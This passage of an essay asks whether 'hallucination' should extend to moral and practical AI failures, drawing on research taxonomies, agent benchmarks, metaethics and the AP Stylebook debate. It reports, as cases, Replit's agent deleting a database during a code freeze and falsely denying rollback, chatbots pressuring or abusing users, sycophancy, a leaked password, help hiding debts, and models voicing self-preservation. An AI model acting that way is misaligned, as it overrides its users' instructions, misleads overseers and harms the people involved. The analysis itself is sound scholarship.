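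Under this scheme, the Replit incident involved two kinds of error. The agent's claim that a rollback could not restore the database was a hallucination because it was a false statement about the state of the system. The deletion was an instruction-following error because Lemkin had declared a code freeze and the agent had received that instruction. Replit called only the rollback claim a hallucination, which fits the scheme. The Cyber Express's definition of hallucination as any "unpredictable or inaccurate" result does not.

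The scheme helps less with Lemkin's accusation that the agent lied. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as a wrong belief about the world, and they put a model that sounds confident despite its own uncertainty in a separate class of *incentive errors*. But their formal definition covers only the claims in the output, so a false statement meets it whether it came from a wrong belief about the database or from training that rewarded a reassuring reply. To tell these apart, someone would have to examine the model as well as its message.

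### A question about credit, then a request

A woman in the United States asks a chatbot whether checking her own credit report will lower her credit score. It says that each check will lower the score by about five points. This is wrong, because checking one's own report doesn't affect the score.

Kim and colleagues' test involves rephrasing the question, for example as "Will my score drop if I look at my own report?" If any version gets a "no", the first answer was a semantic illusion. If the chatbot says "yes" every time without hesitating, the answer is a confabulation. It is also a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, because the checker could take the credit agencies' published rules as the reference world, extract the claim about the five points, and mark it false.

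She then writes that she owes $30,000 on credit cards and asks how to keep her husband from finding out. The chatbot tells her to switch to paperless statements and pay from an account in her own name. It adds that married people have separate credit reports, so a card in her name alone won't appear on his. All of this is correct, and it would probably work.

Kim and colleagues' procedure needs an answer key. If the key lists effective ways to hide a debt, the chatbot has answered correctly and there is no error to classify. If the correct answer in the key is "tell him", every tip about paperless statements is wrong. The original advice would then be classified as a semantic illusion if one rewording led the chatbot to recommend honesty, but the procedure would be measuring agreement with whoever wrote the key. Kim and colleagues also code an explicit refusal as expressed uncertainty. That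 is reasonable when a model declines a trivia question, but it could misclassify a chatbot that refuses to help deceive a husband, since the refusal may involve no uncertainty about how to do it.

The answer isn't a hallucination under the second definition either, because every claim in it is true. The advice also doesn't fit any of Liu and colleagues' other categories, since the chatbot followed its instructions and its plan suits the woman's purpose. If anything is wrong with the advice, the problem concerns her husband, whom the test doesn't take into account.

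Suppose the chatbot had added that her husband has nothing to lose even if she never pays. In California that would be false, because creditors can generally collect one spouse's debt from property the couple own together. The claim would be a hallucination under both definitions. A fact-checker who deleted it would leave the rest of the advice unchanged.

A supporter of a wider meaning could argue that the checker chose the wrong reference world. Liu and colleagues allow clinical guidelines as a reference world, and these describe what doctors ought to do, so a code of ethics could presumably serve too. If the code required spouses to disclose large debts, the checker could mark the claim "you needn't tell him" as false. But the chatbot never made that claim. The checker would have to read it into the advice, and Liu and colleagues define claims as factual assertions that a user can observe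 in the output. They concede that extracting claims is the test designer's choice and that conflict policies can be subjective. Their definition therefore doesn't rule out a moral reference world, but it requires anyone who uses one to say so.

### Valid and erroneous outputs

The best-known theory of why hallucinations occur leaves a similar opening. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their theory starts with a set of plausible outputs already divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). For hallucinations, the errors are outputs that contain a falsehood, but the mathematics works for any division. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum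 and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a way to sidestep "definitional tangles".

The theory also assumes, generously, that the training text contains no errors at all. Even then, Kalai and colleagues prove, a model that has learned to predict that text will usually produce some. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to look at an output and say whether it is valid. Half of the test items for this task are valid outputs and half are random errors. Any language model can do it after a fashion: count an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The share of items that the model misjudges in this way limits how well it can write:

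error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the training text's at that one threshold. Ordinary training keeps δ small.

When the model misjudges an error as valid, it gives that error a high probability, so it will sometimes write the error. When it misjudges valid outputs as errors, it has given them too little probability. Because its probabilities roughly match the training text overall, the missing probability must go to other outputs, and much of it goes to errors.

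Birthdays show the effect best because no pattern connects a person's name to a date, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has never read. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthday facts in its training text appear only once. It seldom gets Einstein's birthday wrong, because the text repeats it many times.

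A moral standard could divide the outputs instead, with the debt advice among the errors, because no term in the inequality refers to truth. *Innovation* (2026) makes this point about an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia.

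But the inequality is much weaker when outputs are divided into morally acceptable and unacceptable ones. It subtracts |V|/|E|, the number of valid outputs divided by the number of errors. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so the subtraction hardly matters. A request for advice about debt has a great many acceptable answers. If there are as many acceptable answers as unacceptable ones, the ratio equals 1, and the formula no longer implies that a model will make any errors, provided it judges validity at least as well as a coin toss.

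The explanation from one-off facts applies even less well to moral judgments. It depends on facts like birthdays, where knowing one doesn't help a model predict another. Moral cases have more in common, and a model that has read thousands of stories about deceived husbands could learn something that applies to this one. The 2026 version lists politeness, along with grammar and spelling, as a learnable pattern on which models make few errors. If honesty between spouses is learnable in the same way, bad advice about it needs a different explanation. One possible explanation is that the training text contains plenty of bad advice for a model to copy. Kalai and colleagues recognize copying as a source of errors but deliberately exclude it from their main result.

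Context is another obstacle. Kalai and colleagues judge an output by the prompt and response alone, and they acknowledge that some errors depend on facts found in neither. Whether advice is good often depends on such facts. If the woman's husband is violent and controls her money, helping her keep a secret from him might be right, and the same answer would move from E to V.

Their argument about incentives applies best to failures of judgment. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model always does at least as well by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a penalty. If a wrong answer loses nine points and "I don't know" loses none, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A test of helpfulness that gave no credit for refusals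 would reward the debt advice in much the same way that ordinary tests reward guesses. A penalty for bad advice is harder to set up, because somebody must first decide which advice is bad, and the chatbot's confidence about how to hide a debt is irrelevant to that decision.

### Failures without a name

The debt advice strengthens the objection that the narrow meaning leaves serious failures without a name. A chatbot with a hallucination rate of zero could still routinely help people deceive their families. Its maker could advertise that rate, and customers might take it to mean that the product was safe.

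Yet most of the failures in the news stories can already be described in ordinary words. Bing's chatbot pressured a man to leave his wife, Gemini abused a student, and Replit's agent disobeyed an order. These descriptions are more exact than "hallucination" and help an engineer see where to start. Replit, for example, responded to the disobedience by putting a barrier between the agent and live data. For the debt advice, "over-compliance" is a reasonable technical term. Some researchers have instead coined "moral hallucination", which shows that they found "hallucination" alone inadequate.

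Calling a problem "hallucination" also seems unlikely to bring it the attention it deserves. Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field, as saying that hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction" among AI researchers. If tests for false claims have struggled under the established name, extending the word to cruelty or deceit may do little to draw attention to those problems.

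The objection is right about measurement, though. Liu and colleagues suggest that tests of agents should separately score whether the agent's claims match the world, whether its actions are valid, and whether it completes the task. An agent that set up the woman's separate account and paperless statements would do well on all three. Anyone who keeps the word narrow therefore needs another measure for conduct with its own standard, such as a written policy on when a chatbot may help one person keep a secret from another. Two graders applying such a policy could often agree, so the need for a test does not by itself make normative failures impossible to measure, but it is a reason to count them separately.

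## The case for speaking of moral and practical hallucinations

Some researchers would rather extend the word "hallucination" to cover conduct than count errors of conduct separately. Those who study AI agents have the most practical reason to do so, because an agent's error may be an action rather than something it writes.

### Misjudged actions

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines agent hallucinations very broadly, as "fabricated or misjudged" human-like behaviors. These can occur at any stage of an agent's work, whether it is planning, using a tool, reading its surroundings, storing information or passing messages to other agents.

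The word "misjudged" extends the label beyond fabrication. Nearly everyone would accept the label for an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, because the agent has fabricated something. But Lin and colleagues also give the example of a user who wants a restaurant suitable for dining with elders. The agent recommends Spicy World, which specializes in very spicy crayfish and boiled fish. In another example, the user wants a picnic for ten people with a food budget of 500 yuan. The agent plans to choose a venue and buy the food, but not to add up the cost. The restaurant is real, and the picnic plan needn't contain a false statement, but both fit badly with what the user wanted.

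*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test for agents that came out two months before the survey, distinguishes hallucinated actions from wrong actions in general. It counts any action that leads to a bad or failed outcome as wrong, and calls a wrong action hallucinated when it results from "fabricated or misperceived information" about the agent's instructions, past steps or current surroundings.

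In one case described by Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to message two colleagues about their passwords. It writes to Mike Chen, then tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson. The click fails and the screen still shows the chat with Mike, but the agent carries on as if the click had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. To reproduce such errors, Zhang and colleagues freeze the situation just before the decision and have a model choose the next action. A second model then judges whether that action is faithful to the situation. The term "practical hallucination" is easiest to defend in cases like the leaked password, because the harm comes directly from a mistake about what was on the screen.

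The two definitions differ on whether a robot hallucinates when it tries to walk before standing up. Zhang and colleagues call this action merely wrong, because it results from bad planning. Lin and colleagues list misordered steps as a cause of "reasoning hallucinations", so the attempt fits their definition even if the robot has correctly registered that it is sitting down.

Zhang and colleagues apply their general rule for what counts as a hallucination inconsistently. One of their three types of hallucination is unfaithfulness to task instructions, which includes overstepping a constraint. Replit's agent fits that type because it deleted the database during a code freeze, but it doesn't meet the general rule, since it had received the freeze order and nothing suggests that it misread the order.

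Both groups judge an action by the user's goal, not by a moral standard. An agent could pay for the picnic from a grandmother's savings without asking her, keep the bill under 500 yuan, and make no error that either definition clearly covers. Extending "hallucination" to actions therefore includes incompetent choices, but not necessarily cruel or dishonest ones.

### Stereotypes, flattery and "ethical violations"

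At least five papers from 2024 to 2026 classify moral or social failures as hallucinations. There may well be more, but five is few compared with the 333 papers defining AI hallucination that Maleki and colleagues collected from work up to October 2023. And most of the five rely on a factual standard.

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, has a category called "ethical violations", which covers harmful, defamatory or legally incorrect content and makes up 6% of hallucinations in some analyses. The examples are all epistemic errors, classed as ethical because of the harm they did. ChatGPT accused a mayor of bribery when he had been the whistleblower, and an airline's chatbot gave a customer the wrong information about a refund. Cossio's formal definition would be hard to extend to errors of judgment, because it compares a model with a function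 that gives the *sole* correct output for every input, and a question such as how a daughter should handle her father's phone calls can have many good answers.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) go further in *LAAF*, a review of research on who is accountable for harm caused by language models. They list five types of hallucination, one of which is "ethical violation (breach of a stated norm)". A true statement can be such a violation, for example if a hospital's chatbot tells one patient about another after being instructed never to do so. Yet their general definition of hallucination is an output that the input, the retrieved documents or the world does not support, and the facts support what the chatbot said. A defender could answer that the hospital's rule is part of the input, so breaking it is a kind of unfaithfulness to the input. That answer works only for norms that somebody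 has written down and given to the model.

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) studied stereotypes using abstract art and inkblots. They asked one group of people what they saw in the images and asked other groups to predict what, say, Republicans or Democrats would see. Two fairly small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, did both tasks, taking on an assigned identity for the first. The researchers then had a model guess from the words alone which political group each answer belonged to.

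Guesses about party based on people's own answers were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. Guesses based on people's predictions of how each party would answer were right 65% of the time, so people had exaggerated the differences somewhat. For GPT-4o mini's predictions, the figure was 90%, or 84% when Llama did the guessing. The differences the models predicted matched neither the real ones nor those in the models' own first answers, and training the models on the participants' answers didn't fix this. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination".

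The name is reasonable, because a prediction about what Democrats see in an inkblot is a factual claim. For the same reason, the name leaves out much of what people object to in stereotyping. Most nurses are women, but a chatbot that assumes a male nurse must be a visitor still treats him unfairly, even though the generalization it relies on is accurate. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) treats social bias as a possible cause of hallucination rather than a type of it.

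Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is a form of hallucination. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) calls it "a new form of hallucination" and gives the example of a chatbot that agrees that the sun revolves around the Earth. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2024) treats hallucination as a distinct phenomenon, since a model can produce falsehoods without any influence from the user. There is a stronger case for calling sycophancy hallucination than there is for most other failures, especially if over-compliance underlies both. But unlike the chatbot in the sun example, a model that praises the daughter's firmness toward her father need not be saying anything false.

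*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) extends the word to "the simulation of concern itself", after a small experiment in which models wrote as though they wanted to preserve themselves. The fault, as in Roose's complaint about invented emotions, is that the text presents a point of view the machine does not have. The closest case for persuasion is still Yadlin and Marciano's study of news about ChatGPT.

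The 2025 paper *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* gives supporters of a wider meaning a better argument than any of these definitions. It argues that calling an output a hallucination is already a normative judgment, because readers are judging whether the output is useful. A novelist who asks for a convincing fake precedent and receives *Pellworth* has no complaint, but the tenant does. If the label already depends on what people want from an answer, it seems arbitrary to exclude wanting the answer to be morally decent. However, *Pellworth* is invented whatever the reader wants, and the reader's purpose only determines whether that matters.

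### The Passau project

A German project explicitly extends the term "hallucination" to moral errors. Ethicist Karoline Reinhardt and computational linguist Annette Hautli-Janisz lead "Moral Hallucinations in Large Language Models", which the German Research Foundation is funding from July 2026 to June 2029. The University of Passau's *DFG project ‘Moral Hallucinations’ investigates moral errors in large language models* quotes Reinhardt as saying that moral hallucinations involve "distortions in moral argumentation structures" as well as unreliable information.

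Reinhardt adds that these failures often occur when people are "vulnerable, seeking advice, or at a loss". This is a serious argument for extending the term. People who ask a chatbot what they owe a parent or a friend may be asking because they can't work it out, which makes it hard for them to notice a poor argument. A fluent moral argument can win their trust much as a fluent citation can.

The team plans to ask what characterizes a moral hallucination, how its arguments are built, and how they relate to moral judgment in philosophical theories. It will also study what follows if a model's moral claims are hallucinations and not merely biased, what happens when people use models as moral advisors, and how a model could flag such outputs. The project is five months old and the defining features are among its questions, so it would be unfair to expect a finished definition yet.

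The announcement offers a provisional definition, "moral fallacies that deviate significantly from human values". The English text is a machine translation from German, as Haimerl (2026) notes in the version dated June 30, so "fallacies" may not be the researchers' exact choice. Still, the phrase combines two different standards, since a fallacy is a fault in an argument, whereas a deviation from human values is a fault in its conclusion. A valid argument can reach a monstrous conclusion from a monstrous premise, and people often defend decent conclusions with bad arguments.

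### What a chatbot could make up about a promise

The project's example is a user who asks whether keeping a promise is always a moral duty. Suppose he has promised to help a friend move on Saturday, and his mother has just gone into the hospital. The chatbot tells him he must help the friend, and gives reasons.

| Part of the answer | What the chatbot writes | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
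| A fact | A 2014 study of 900 friendships found that none survived a broken promise. | Look for the study |
| A philosopher's view | W. D. Ross taught that a promise binds whatever happens. | Read Ross, who thought that other duties can outweigh a promise |
| A consensus | Nearly all ethicists now agree that promises have no exceptions. | Survey ethicists |
| An inference | Broken promises weaken trust, so nobody may ever break one. | See whether the conclusion follows |
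| The verdict | You must help your friend on Saturday. | Disputed |

The study, the account of Ross and the consensus are all claims about the world, so the ordinary narrow meaning of "hallucination" covers them if they are false. Kim and colleagues would only add the condition that the chatbot states them without expressing doubt. The false consensus may do the most harm, because it can make the user think his hesitation has no respectable support.

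The inference is faulty in a different way. Broken promises tend to weaken trust, but the conclusion follows only if nothing ever matters more than trust, which the chatbot has not argued. Both Cossio and Chaturvedi et al. already count faulty logic as hallucination. A project on distorted moral arguments could study the inference without deciding any moral question, because people who disagree about promises can agree that the argument has a gap.

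If an editor deletes all four reasons, the chatbot's answer is just "You must help your friend on Saturday." It contains no invented source or bad argument. Whether it can be false depends on which view is correct in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true.

### Whether a verdict can be false

*Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, a moral verdict can be false just as a date can, so "moral hallucination" makes sense even when it refers only to the verdict. But accepting realism is not enough to determine which verdicts are false, because two realists may agree that there is a fact about what the man owes his friend and disagree about what it is.

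*Error theorists*, such as the philosopher J. L. Mackie, think that moral claims are attempts to state facts of a kind that doesn't exist. On this view, "You must help your friend" and "You must go to your mother" are both false. If every confident false statement is a hallucination, so is every confident statement of moral duty, and we can't use the word to separate good advice from bad.

For *expressivists*, a person who calls something wrong is mainly expressing an attitude toward it, such as disapproval. In the simplest version, which A. J. Ayer made famous in the 1930s, moral verdicts are neither true nor false. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn try to show that people may still call moral claims true or false. On their account, though, someone who calls a moral claim false is taking a moral position against it. Calling an AI's moral verdict a "hallucination" would then express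 a moral objection, even though the word sounds like a scientific finding.

*Relativists* hold that a moral claim is true or false relative to a standard, such as the code of a society. The verdict could be false by the code of a community that puts parents first and true by the code of one that treats promises as sacred. This view is closest to Liu and colleagues' scheme, in which the checker must name a reference world before marking anything false. But it can be hard to choose the code, since a man who grew up between two communities may be asking because their codes conflict.

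So only realism and relativism straightforwardly allow some verdicts about duty to be true and others false. A supporter of the wider meaning can avoid this dispute by relying on faithfulness instead, since an answer can be faithful to its source without being true. If a hospital gives its chatbot a written code of ethics and the chatbot misapplies it, the answer is unfaithful on any of the four views. But the checker has found only a departure from the hospital's code, which may itself be wrong.

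### Comparing answers with human values

Speaking of "human values" seems to be another way to avoid metaethics, because researchers can survey what people value. Many do so using moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others trace moral judgments to a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

The surveys reveal a problem with the standard. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models with people from 19 cultural contexts and found that the models understate the moral differences among those people. A model that averages human values can still misrepresent the people who hold them. If half of a town would send the man to his mother and the other half would send him to his friend, a chatbot that told him to split the day might be close to the average but match nobody's view.

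Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differ from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and that the gap widens as models become more capable. This gap doesn't establish that the most capable models have the worst moral hallucinations, though they may, because departing from common values isn't always a moral error. A person who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it also departed from the values of most people around them.

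Replacing the public with experts helps less than one might hope. MoReBench pairs 1,000 moral dilemmas with checklists, written by professional philosophers, of the points a good analysis should cover. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) examines why models score poorly on it. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4's free-form answers scored 68% against the philosophers' checklists. When Zhu and Lazar instead had the model write its own checklists, as the philosophers had done, these covered 88% of what the philosophers had listed.

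They also found that 44% of the human checklists broke the benchmark's own rule that items should be general. Rewriting those items raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Across eleven models and 100 cases, the philosophers' lists omitted more than twice as many of the models' considerations as the models' lists omitted of the philosophers'. At least some of the models' apparent moral failure was therefore due to flaws in the human checklists.

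The result is weaker evidence about whether the models choose well. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, only slightly less than the leading models, although its free-form answers scored only 54%. Listing considerations seems to be the easy part. Zhu and Lazar distinguish it from weighing them and recommending an action accordingly.

A defender of the Passau standard can reply that disagreement has limits. Ethicists argue about whether a promise outweighs a hospital visit, but hardly anyone thinks that promises to poor people don't count, or that a chatbot should tell a student to die. "Deviate significantly" could mean falling outside the range of views that any sizable moral tradition defends. Under that rule, the chatbot could tell the man to go to his friend or to his mother without hallucinating, but it would have to admit that people disagree. Factual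 tests also need agreed rules for disputed cases, as in the argument over where Sherlock Holmes lives.

This test is workable for extreme cases. It would catch Gemini's message to the student, and probably the advice to shame a father until he is afraid to call. It detects answers that almost everyone rejects, which the word "unacceptable" already describes. It doesn't show that an answer outside the range is false or made up, because traditions can share a mistake.

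### Reasons that do not match the choice

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that evaluations of models' moral competence focus on whether models match human judgments and may miss the models' reasoning. A study from March 2026 provides relevant evidence if the reasoning is the right place to look for moral hallucinations.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six classic dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and collected more than 600 answers. A judging model sorted the justifications into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About half of human adults reason mainly at Stage 4, where rules and social order matter most, but 86% of the models' answers fell into Stages 5 and 6, where reasoning rests on abstract principles. Asking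 the models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

Kasat and colleagues then compared the models' justifications with their choices. For most models the two broadly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models justified their choices in the language of Stages 5 and 6 while choosing actions scored at Stages 3 and 4. This "moral decoupling", as the paper calls it, was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in two large models with extra training in reasoning. Kasat and colleagues suspect that alignment training has taught models how mature moral reasoning sounds without teaching them to reason that way.

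One weakness of the measure is that Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not to their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife. A person can defend either stealing it or not stealing it at almost any stage, so it is unclear what makes a choice "Stage 3". Kasat and colleagues also concede that their judging models may give higher scores to lofty language, that they have not checked the scores against human raters, and that the top stages resemble what alignment training rewards.

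The finding still gives some support to one version of the extension. A model that cites human dignity for a choice that dignity had no part in has invented a justification, much as a chatbot invents a legal precedent. A researcher can look for this mismatch without first deciding which choice is right. But the scores can't show what produced the choice, and Kasat and colleagues say that finding out would require studying the models' internal workings.

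More exact names for such mismatches already exist, including two that make clear what a researcher would compare. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral hypocrisy", a gap between a model's abstract principles and its concrete judgments, and "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to who the user seems to be.

The study does not support calling bad verdicts hallucinations. A chatbot that praised the father's dignity and then recommended shaming him would be inconsistent, and a test for decoupling might catch it. If it recommended shaming him because shame would stop the calls, its reason would match its advice, and the test would find no decoupling.

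## The case for dropping the word

Kim and colleagues would narrow the meaning of "hallucination" and the Passau project would widen it, but both would keep the word. Other critics want to stop using it for AI, even for an invented court case like *Pellworth*. They object that language models don't perceive anything, that the word is borrowed from mental illness, and that it makes a fault in a product sound like a symptom. A replacement term can meet one of these objections without meeting the others.

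### Perception, illness and blame

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside cause. Smith, Greaves and Panch point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that a language model has no sensory experiences, so it can't mistake one for reality. They argue that it is making something up instead. Bender and Inie add in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026) that the software produces good and bad output by the same process, and that the difference exists only for the people who interpret it.

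The complaint about senses is the weaker of the two. Words often change meaning, and "hallucinate" meant to blunder when it entered English. Bender and Inie's point matters more, because "hallucination" suggests a lapse from a normal state in which the system sees things as they are. But they overstate it. Some of the detectors that Kim and colleagues re-evaluated read a model's internal activity and catch some of its errors, so the activity behind right and wrong answers can differ even though the same process produces both.

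The objection about illness comes from psychiatrists. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, call the term inaccurate and stigmatizing, both to people who experience hallucinations and to AI systems. Their editorial has no data on whether the term changes how anyone treats patients. A more recent paper, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), defends the comparison. It argues that filling in gaps is basic to human perception and memory, and that psychiatry and AI research could learn from each other's accounts of how this goes wrong. But it also finds that models' errors often resemble pathological mistakes more than everyday ones, which is unlikely to reassure someone worried about stigma.

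The third objection is that the word can excuse companies. People can't help hallucinating, so when a company says its chatbot hallucinates, the fault can sound like something that happened to the chatbot, even though the company designed it, tested it and chose to sell it. Pearson calls this the word's "exculpatory function". He draws on the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who argue that the word presents false output as an exception to a general ability to report reality. He also draws on the writer Naomi Klein, who argues that it excuses the machines' errors while feeding the industry's favorite myth.

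Pearson found Klein's account so satisfying that he suspected himself of confirmation bias and looked into the word's origins. Tait and Mjolsness were using it in the 1980s, long before anyone was selling chatbots. Pearson therefore doubts that anyone coined it to mislead, and thinks that promoters adopted an existing word because it was useful to them. He would rather revive the image researchers' sense, in which a system hallucinates everything it generates, useful or not.

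Google's remark about hallucinations in its post on Gemini's images is a good example of what Pearson describes. But xAI explained away Grok's posts without any term from psychiatry, so a company that wants to shift blame doesn't need the word "hallucination". Experiments are needed to find out whether readers blame companies less when they see it.

### The request to the AP Stylebook

In August 2026 a message on Bluesky asked the Associated Press (AP), whose Stylebook many American newsrooms follow, to ban "hallucinate" from reporting on AI fabrications, calling it "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), AP did not seem ready to change its position but was open to discussing the question and might revisit it.

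AP itself used the word in August 2023, when its guidance warned newsrooms about generative AI's tendency to "hallucinate" (Poynter, 2023). It has since been willing to discourage jargon. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) notes that the May 2026 edition advises writers to avoid "vibe coding", slang for programming with AI tools, except in quotations.

A month after the Bluesky request, AP posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. The post did not mention "hallucinate", but the rule, read strictly, would exclude the word. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident metaphysical pronouncements. Dean Ball of OpenAI answered that a definition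 of "think" is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems.

The reply most relevant to "hallucinate" came from Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who wrote that people routinely use mental words without meaning them literally. His example was an AP film review that described the fictional robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. Similarly, a reporter who writes that a chatbot hallucinated a court case needn't believe that it saw one. This answers the objection about perception, but not the complaint that the word is "industry-friendly".

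AP's usual way of deciding such questions doesn't favor banning "hallucinate". In April 2026, the Stylebook's editor, Anna Jo Bratton, explained to ACES (2026), a society for editors, why AP had made "healthcare" one word. "We usually don't make a change unless the reasoning is overwhelming," she said, and by then usage heavily favored the one-word spelling. A ban on "hallucinate" would go against common usage.

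AP's advice on what to write may be more useful than a ban. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), AP wants journalists to describe a system's function and track record, and to name its makers and the people it might affect. A reporter who followed this advice would write that a named company's chatbot cited a court case that doesn't exist, and that a tenant who relied on it could lose a deposit. The same advice would produce a clear sentence about the chatbot that told a woman to shame her father, and neither sentence would need a special noun.

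### Confabulation, fabrication and plainer words

Researchers who count errors need a noun for them, and Smith and colleagues propose "confabulation", the medical term that Kim and colleagues use for one class of errors. The word keeps the idea of building an answer out of existing knowledge, expectations and context, which is fairly close to how a model fills a gap with patterns from its training text. Smith and colleagues admit that it is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination". They also claim that it doesn't imply consciousness, which is doubtful because their own definition refers to a "false memory".

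The objection about illness also applies to "confabulation", because Smith and colleagues' list of conditions in which people confabulate includes dementia, schizophrenia and brain injury. They hope more faithful terms will help "build trust and drive adoption", so the word needn't trouble anyone who wants to promote AI.

Technical writers have given "confabulation" conflicting meanings. Kim and colleagues use it only for confident errors that persist however the question is worded, such as a chatbot consistently claiming that checking your own credit report lowers your score. The DREAM report on medical scans (*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*) includes a different definition, from Farquhar and colleagues. They use the word for arbitrary errors, where the answer changes unpredictably when the same question is repeated, which excludes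 the consistent error about credit.

Some researchers prefer "fabrication", which is plainer and has no connection with illness. It fits *Pellworth* perfectly. It fits less well when a summary dates a 2019 vaccine approval to 2021, which looks more like a slip than an invention. The word can also suggest intent, since people who fabricate evidence usually know what they are doing. Critics who think "hallucination" too forgiving may like that, but "fabrication" then implies that the machine has a motive, just as "hallucination" implies that it has senses.

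Hatem and colleagues first favored "AI confabulations". Then a physician, Teva Brender, replied that this term also made software sound alive, and they switched to "AI misinformation", which ChatGPT also suggested when they asked it. The term is easy to understand and doesn't stigmatize anyone, but it doesn't distinguish inventing a falsehood from repeating one. A chatbot that accurately repeats an error from a web page spreads misinformation, but an engineer would have to fix the search results, not the chatbot's tendency to make things up.

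Bender and Inie suggest "undesirable output", which meets all three objections but has almost no specific meaning. It covers an invented precedent, an insult, a needless refusal and the one-word reply "red" from Snapchat's chatbot.

### Soft and hard bullshit

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow propose replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt therefore held that bullshit "need not be false" (quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*).

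Hicks and colleagues distinguish *soft* bullshit, which is anything produced without regard for the truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is up to. Humphries calls this "the nature of the enterprise" in a recording for the University of Arkansas' *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*. A student who writes confidently about a book he hasn't read is producing the hard kind. He may not care whether his sentences are true, but he wants the teacher to think he is reporting what he learned.

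"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for truth. If the program has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that they are to produce convincing, human-like text, which is often true, but only because true sentences are often the likely ones. The term applies to ChatGPT and not to a rock, which is also indifferent to truth, because ChatGPT produces sentences that look like claims.

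"ChatGPT is bullshit" is less sure about hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention. The paper suggests that the program's function might count as one. If that function is to imitate a human speaker, then the program presents itself as a conversational partner with beliefs and aims, and so misleads people about what kind of thing they are talking to. This description fits one part of Roose's evening with Bing better than "hallucination" does, because "I'm in love with you" mainly misrepresented the speaker.

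*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* questions whether Frankfurt's category, which is partly moral, applies to language models. The claim about design describes next-word prediction well, but developers can then reward a model for correct answers or for admitting ignorance. A system trained that way is designed partly for accuracy, even if it achieves this imperfectly.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody could use the word "bullshit" to count errors. Hicks and colleagues hold that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right, so the correct explanation of dementia and the imaginary *Pellworth* case would get the same label. The label may still be a useful warning to the public.

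### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn the idea into something measurable. They compare what a model tells a user with what it "believes", meaning the probability it gives to a statement when asked a separate multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is:

BI = 1 − |r|

r = (mean of p when y = 1 − mean of p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

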